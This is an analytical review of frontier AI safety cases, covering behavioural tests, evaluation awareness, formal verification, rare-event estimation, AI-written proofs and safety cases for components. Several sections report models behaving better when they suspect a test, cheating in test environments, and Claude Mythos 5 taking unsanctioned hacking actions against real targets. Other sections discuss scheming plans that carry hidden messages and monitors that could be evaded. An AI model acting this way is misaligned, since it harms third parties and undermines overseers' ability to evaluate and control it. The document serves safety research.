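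Other safeguards may depend on the model too. Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind uses Gemini to write and review code, possibly including the monitors and tests that will later check Gemini's successors. Anthropic's August risk report assesses Claude models and includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies the rules of Assurance 2.0 to part of an argument that a model can't help with cyberattacks. That part has only seven components, but an assessor needs about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% confidence overall. The paper suggests that separate lines of support for the same claim might lower that requirement, and DeepMind arranged its tests this way. But Barrett and colleagues recommend requiring that a model lack both of the abilities DeepMind tested, because they think a model with only one could still cause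 severe harm.

The 2025 paper obtains the individual probabilities by having language models act as experts in a Delphi exercise, a structured way of pooling estimates. This makes the numbers easier to reproduce but doesn't show that they are accurate.

Software updates also affect the two kinds of safety case differently. When a vehicle developer releases an update, the assessor needs some confidence that it made nothing worse. An inability argument relies on what a model cannot do, while the developer is trying to make the model more capable. Planning, understanding what other people know, and working out how its surroundings work all make a model more useful but could also help it scheme. Barrett and colleagues therefore want the case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. The period of about four months has no measurable limit of this kind.

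The greatest difference is whether the tests represent the operational profile. The shuttle's 4,602 obstacles represent those it will meet, so they can support a bound on its failure rate. DeepMind's 16 evaluations give no such bound for Gemini, because they do not represent the work that Google's employees give it. Barrett and colleagues note that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the formula used for the shuttle, showing that with 99% confidence would take about 4.6 billion representative trials without a failure.

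### When the model recognises the test

A language model may behave differently in a test because it can often recognise an evaluation from the wording or the artificial situation, whereas a detector responds to the same image in the same way whether or not it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee AI models are weakening. In AISI's testing, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

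A model can notice a test and still behave as usual, so the 96% doesn't measure how misleading the results are. But the error could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves on one task in ten when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects 96% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 0.4%. If it never suspects a test in ordinary use, its real rate there will be 10%, which is 25 times higher. More tests of the same kind would make the 0.4% estimate more precise but no closer to 10%.

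There is some evidence that a model may cheat less when told it is being tested. In one of peralice's test environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. An evaluator who saw only the 7% rate would have underestimated the rate without the line by a factor of almost five. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, the comparison covers one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

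At Anthropic, investigators use tools that read a model's internal activity to detect whether it recognizes a test, and a judge then scores whether that awareness shaped an important choice. Cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this happened in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

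The opposite mistake, taking real targets for simulated ones, has already affected people outside the tests. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network but left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one run it tried to get malicious code into a real developer's software. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

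Evaluators therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or awareness of the test.

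The evaluators can be wrong about the test as well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases from an outside partner's evaluations in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases but missed the fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. In a safety case, the isolation of the test environment would usually be an assumption, and here that assumption was false.

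### Whether these count as safety cases, and whether they help

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice. The usual reason for using safety cases is that they have worked in other industries. That record gives no reason to expect safety cases to work for AI if developers don't also adopt the techniques those industries use.

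Their main complaint is that frontier AI safety cases try to justify releasing a finished model. In aerospace, they write, a system is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". A safety case for an AI model would cover decisions such as removing weapons information from the training data or avoiding a design that hides the model's reasoning. The case would continue after release until the developer retires the model.

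Feakins and colleagues also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent. Clymer and colleagues limit their analysis to catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that level, and who would decide. In established practice, engineers identify the hazard first and then assess how likely and how severe the harm is.

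As an alternative, Feakins and colleagues use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to diagram an argument about two hazards: a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and a model that can help people make weapons of mass destruction. For each hazard, the argument has separate goals for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The diagram shows where evidence from each stage belongs, but not how much confidence that evidence deserves. Frontier AI has no record comparable to aviation's long experience of which development practices lead to safe aircraft. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that it also lacks the industry standards from which other fields derive their safety requirements, and they expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose neural networks.

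Other critics doubt that developers should write safety cases at all. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that "testing can stop" once a developer has a single compelling case.

Feakins and colleagues reply that both objections apply to badly made safety cases. A good one collects evidence about risk throughout development, and British defence rules require safety work to continue through a system's life. Feakins and colleagues accept that there is a real danger of writing a safety case to confirm a decision already made, which safety engineers call "paper safety". Their reply answers Bowen and colleagues fairly well, but it is less convincing against Greenblatt, because companies under commercial pressure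 may well produce badly made safety cases.

Barrett and colleagues offer outside review as a safeguard. To counter confirmation bias, their reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe. They list 20 defeaters for DeepMind's argument. DeepMind had already identified ten of them, and the reviewers found the other ten. But DeepMind neither estimated the risk from the ten it knew about nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

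## Attempts to give frontier AI stronger evidence than behavioural tests

Outside reviewers can find the weak points in a test-based safety case, but review adds no evidence about rare behaviour or untested situations. Some researchers hope to get that evidence from mathematical proof, and others from statistical methods that estimate the probability of events too rare to appear in a sample. Proof has advanced fastest for ordinary software, because AI models can now write proofs that used to take experts years.

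### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

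The campus shuttle's braking proof already has this form, with the assumptions about speed, delay and brakes as its world model, the braking goal as its specification, and a theorem prover as its verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want similar proofs for far more capable systems, whose surroundings may include people, power grids or viruses.

The AI itself can stay a black box, because nobody has to prove anything about its billions of internal numbers. It might propose a schedule for a power grid, for example, and a "gatekeeper" would put the schedule into effect only after proving it safe. A plan from a scheming AI would have to pass the same check as a plan from an honest one.

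Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. A standard set of tests, which is roughly what DeepMind ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, is at level 2, and strong guarantees begin at level 8. But even a level 10 proof holds only relative to the world model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, they write, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

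(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in 1,000, a plan of 1,000 steps has a guarantee of about 37%. Raising that to 99% requires an ε of about one in 100,000. The formula also holds only if ε applies at each step given that the model has been right so far. Otherwise the errors could add up, as with the frame-by-frame perception bounds, and leave no guarantee in the first example. Someone also has to estimate ε by comparing the model with the world.

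A plan that passes the check could still carry a hidden message or side effect. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests proving that the AI's solution is also the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Most engineering problems have many acceptable solutions, though, and choosing among 1,024 of them can convey 10 bits. According to the paper, developers may have to limit how much information an AI can convey this way instead of preventing it entirely.

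### Objections about the world and about harm

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would have lowered the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

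Dickson expects worse difficulties with threats such as engineered viruses. To predict exactly what a new virus would do, a world model would have to simulate a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model doesn't have to be exact if its errors are on the safe side. For example, a model that assumes braking of at least 4 m/s² also covers every car that brakes harder. For a virus, the paper proposes checking whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell, since a virus that can't enter cells can't infect anyone. The check would also block some useful gene therapies. It takes far less computation than simulating a body, but it supports a narrower claim. Dickson had pointed out that a DNA sequence can do harm if someone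 inserts it into cells by gene editing, which a check on cell entry would miss. Someone still has to list the ways harm could happen, which a prover can't do.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the scheme only moves the problem, because developers must now convince people that the world model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because people can only check assumptions they know about. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. But such a model might exist only inside the AI, where nobody could audit it, and they concede that models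 of human behaviour may face a trade-off between being accurate and being understandable.

Harm is also difficult to specify, because whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it. Developers could use a measurable proxy for harm, but a capable system may find ways to satisfy the proxy and still do damage. The reply to critics concedes that safe chatbots are not a promising use of the approach. It recommends well-understood domains such as electricity grids and supply chains, where engineers can specify which states the system must never enter.

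In those domains, engineers can also prove that a simpler backup controller could still recover the system after the next couple of steps, and hand over to the backup when that stops being true. They then don't have to prove the advanced controller safe over a long period. This is a good design for a power grid, but it offers little for a model used for writing and conversation, because nobody has defined the states from which a conversation can be recovered.

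*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area, and says that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests that AI systems could learn world models whose error people can measure. If that worked in complex environments, it would supply the missing ε, but the paper is mainly a research vision.

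### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and should finish at the end of 2027. It first aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work behind a gatekeeper, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

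Both halves of the plan have changed. Dalrymple writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme cancelled a strand that would have trained specialised AI to write models and proofs, because general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire these skills anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in the revised programme plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million set aside for this work has gone to software tools. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

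By autumn 2026, most of the programme's visible output was theoretical. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several completed theory projects and others still running, including one led by Radu Calinescu, whose method for designing controllers around measured perception errors appeared earlier. The theory teams are meant to produce a common language for world models, specifications and proofs. Dalrymple has proposed demonstrating a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure. The programme was still accepting applications for cybersecurity funding. Neither Ammann's plan nor the project list reports a frontier model working behind a gatekeeper.

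### Proofs about the networks themselves

Hatfield-Dodds considers even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, far too large for current verification tools. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved facts about the accuracy of much smaller networks. These were transformers, the kind of network behind language models, with a single layer, and each had to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs, so a computer can prove the network's accuracy by trying them all. With 20 numbers there would be about 10³⁶ inputs, too many to try.

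Gross and colleagues looked for shorter, "compact" proofs. They first worked out that a network finds the largest number mainly by giving larger numbers more weight. This let them cover many inputs at once by bounding how far the smaller numbers could distort the answer. The computation needed for one such proof grows with the cube of the number of possible values, which is only about 262,000 for 64 values. Even shorter proofs ignored more detail and guaranteed a lower minimum accuracy.

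"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tested 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks and found that better explanations of a network gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was the part of each network that no explanation covered. A proof has to assume the worst about that part, and these worst-case errors accumulate from one step of the calculation to the next, of which a frontier model has many more.

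In a follow-up the same year, Gross and other colleagues examined networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and ran about three times as fast as trying every input. The speedup is modest because there were only 14,400 inputs. These tasks also have exact answers, unlike most of what language models do.

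Ammann's plan relies on a different kind of proof for networks that control physical systems. The proof rests on a certificate, such as an energy-like quantity that falls at every step until the system settles. An AI searches for the certificate because finding one may be very hard, but checking it is comparatively easy. This approach suits a network that stabilises a power grid, because engineers can write down the grid's physics.

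### Estimating behaviour too rare to see

If a model misbehaves on one query in ten million, a test of 65,536 queries has less than a 1% chance of showing it. The same model would misbehave about 100 times a day in a service that answers a billion queries a day.

In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways of estimating such probabilities. They used language models with one, two or four layers and asked how often each would rank a particular rare token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely output. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true rates, which ranged from about one in a billion to one in 100,000. They then used each method to estimate those rates from only 65,536 runs.

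The more accurate methods used importance sampling. They searched for inputs that tend to produce the rare token, tested those more often than they would occur naturally, and gave each hit less weight to compensate. If this makes a one-in-ten-million event 10,000 times more common, a test of about 66,000 inputs produces about 66 hits, each counted as one ten-thousandth of a hit. In the simplest case, the estimate then has a standard error of about 12%. The other methods fitted a curve to the model's internal values and estimated the rare event's probability from the curve's tail. Both approaches did better than plain random sampling.

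Importance sampling depends on a search for inputs that lead to the rare token. If the search finds only half of the ways in which inputs do so, the estimate will usually be about half the true figure, and the results will not show the shortfall. The method also needs an exact description of the inputs and of the event, and "tries to deceive the user" is not exact in the way that "outputs this token" is.

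Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tackled larger models in 2025 with *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. A language model assigns a probability to every token it might output next, so evaluators can calculate how likely a specific dangerous answer is without waiting for it to appear. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of n queries rises in a regular way as n grows:

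ln(−ln p_max) ≈ a − b ln n

They estimate a and b from the riskiest queries in a small test and extend the line. In an invented example, −ln p_max halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 |

An evaluator who ran the first 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see nothing wrong, but could use the trend to predict problems at a million queries. Jones and colleagues made forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, and 86% of their forecasts of the highest risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. A safety case could use such a forecast if it allowed for an error of well over a factor of ten.

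The forecast assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data and that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. The second assumption fails if users share a successful way around the model's safeguards. It also fails if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, because the forecast then starts from elicitation probabilities that are too low.

### When AI writes the proofs

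Two of the researchers behind the compact proofs, Gross and Agrawal, have since worked on ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the total length. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction.

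The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that no input of up to 64 MB could make the program fail the test, whereas fuzzing applies the same pass-or-fail check to only a sample of inputs. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow the program's memory.

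That oracle is narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a program passes if it exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. A library that unpacks a file into the wrong data would also pass. Claude proved a stronger property for the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib, showing that the code follows the published standard, but this was possible only because people had already written that standard.

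The proofs also assume a model of the computer, in this case a RISC-V processor running Linux. Many more real systems use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what the two companies believe is the first published proof to cover a complete program running on Linux and x86. AI models did the work with guidance from human experts.

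The programming-languages researcher Alcides Fonseca recalls in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that engineers used to verify only a small core of a program or a simplified model of it. For Amazon's access-control language Cedar, for example, they verified a model and relied on tests to show that it agreed with the separate version customers used. A proof about the machine code needs no such comparison and doesn't depend on the compiler. Cheap proof therefore helps more with unproved interfaces than with the other gaps that let faults past earlier proofs. It also lets engineers repeat the proof after every update, although Fonseca warns that AI companies currently subsidise the price and may raise it.

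Making proofs easier to produce does much less to prevent wrong specifications. Mathematics gives a rough measure of this problem. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI, or 13%, did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. A proof checker can't detect this error, because it checks only whether the proof establishes the statement in the file.

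Mathematicians can sometimes compare the statement they are proving with a trusted one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that AI agents wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in just under two weeks, and that a separate program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, a public library of formal mathematics. No library contains an agreed formal statement of "the shuttle does not hit people". The Ethereum Foundation's list of what readers must still trust in one recent software proof includes the processor specification, the theorem statements and the tools that translated the code for the prover. In Ammann's words, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

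For the shuttle, an AI model could plausibly prove the braking software correct down to its machine instructions and redo the proof whenever the code changes. The engineers would still have to measure the brakes and test the detector. Someone other than the AI model should write the specification, so that the same misunderstanding doesn't end up in the program, the specification and the proof.

Frontier AI developers could use such proofs for the software around a model. A control argument relies on ordinary software to confine and monitor the model, so a critic in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* seems too dismissive in saying that better software security, though welcome, is "not really an AI safety agenda". Theorem has proved isolation properties of a sandbox (a closed environment for running untrusted programs) built on a small academic operating system.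 Such a proof wouldn't have prevented the 2026 incidents in which a configuration error connected Claude's test environment to the real internet, unless it had also covered the network configuration.

### Safety cases for models used as components

Most organisations that use a frontier model didn't build it and can't inspect its training. They need the developer's claims and assumptions in a component safety case that they can include in their own. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers do not currently provide these.

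They discovered the problem by playing the roles of engineers and managers at RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work beside people in car factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots. The team tried to reuse DeepMind's argument that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, and found that it didn't transfer:

- DeepMind's claim covers use inside Google, where the company can assume its own staff and procedures are watching. A customer gets the model without that oversight.
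- RobotCorp wanted a very low risk of injury and losses below $10 million, a limit 100 times lower than the reviewers' threshold for severe harm.
- The case still contained unresolved defeaters.

The team therefore had to build its own control argument. It added monitoring of the agent's code, changes to the robots so that harmful code would do less damage, and ways to shut the affected systems down. Doubts remained because the agent might act faster than people can respond, and code it has already written may be in customers' robots, so switching off the agent would not remove faults in that code. The top claim's target of one in 10,000 also had no derivation. The team eventually changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in more controls and evidence.

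The claim would be valid for three months. If the model changed, even from Gemini 2.5 to 2.6, the agent would not be allowed to add code until the team had checked the new version.

A small group ran this trial over 12 weeks without real robots, and there is no evidence yet for the new controls. But the criticism about missing information doesn't depend on those details, and other industries already have a remedy. Standards for industrial electronics (IEC 61508), cars (ISO 26262) and railways (EN 50129) require suppliers to state the conditions under which a component's safety claim holds. Under IEC 61508, suppliers do this in a safety manual.

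The shuttle's detector would be easy to sell this way. Its supplier could state the tested miss rate of a named version and the test conditions. The buyer would then know to keep the shuttle off wet roads and to repeat the test at a site with different obstacles.

A developer of a general model can't offer one failure rate for all customers, because each has a different operational profile. Barrett and colleagues ask for information a developer could realistically supply: the assumptions behind its claims, known failure modes, known ways the model could be attacked or could scheme, and capability results tied to an exact configuration. RobotCorp could use the capability results to decide how capable an adversary its controls must withstand.

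An inability case with no assumptions about oversight would save customers much of this work, but Barrett and colleagues expect that such arguments will no longer be viable for the most capable models. A trustworthiness argument that held in any setting would help just as much, but they know of none. Until someone produces one, every company that builds a safety-critical product on a frontier model has to design its own controls, usually knowing much less than the developer about how the model fails.
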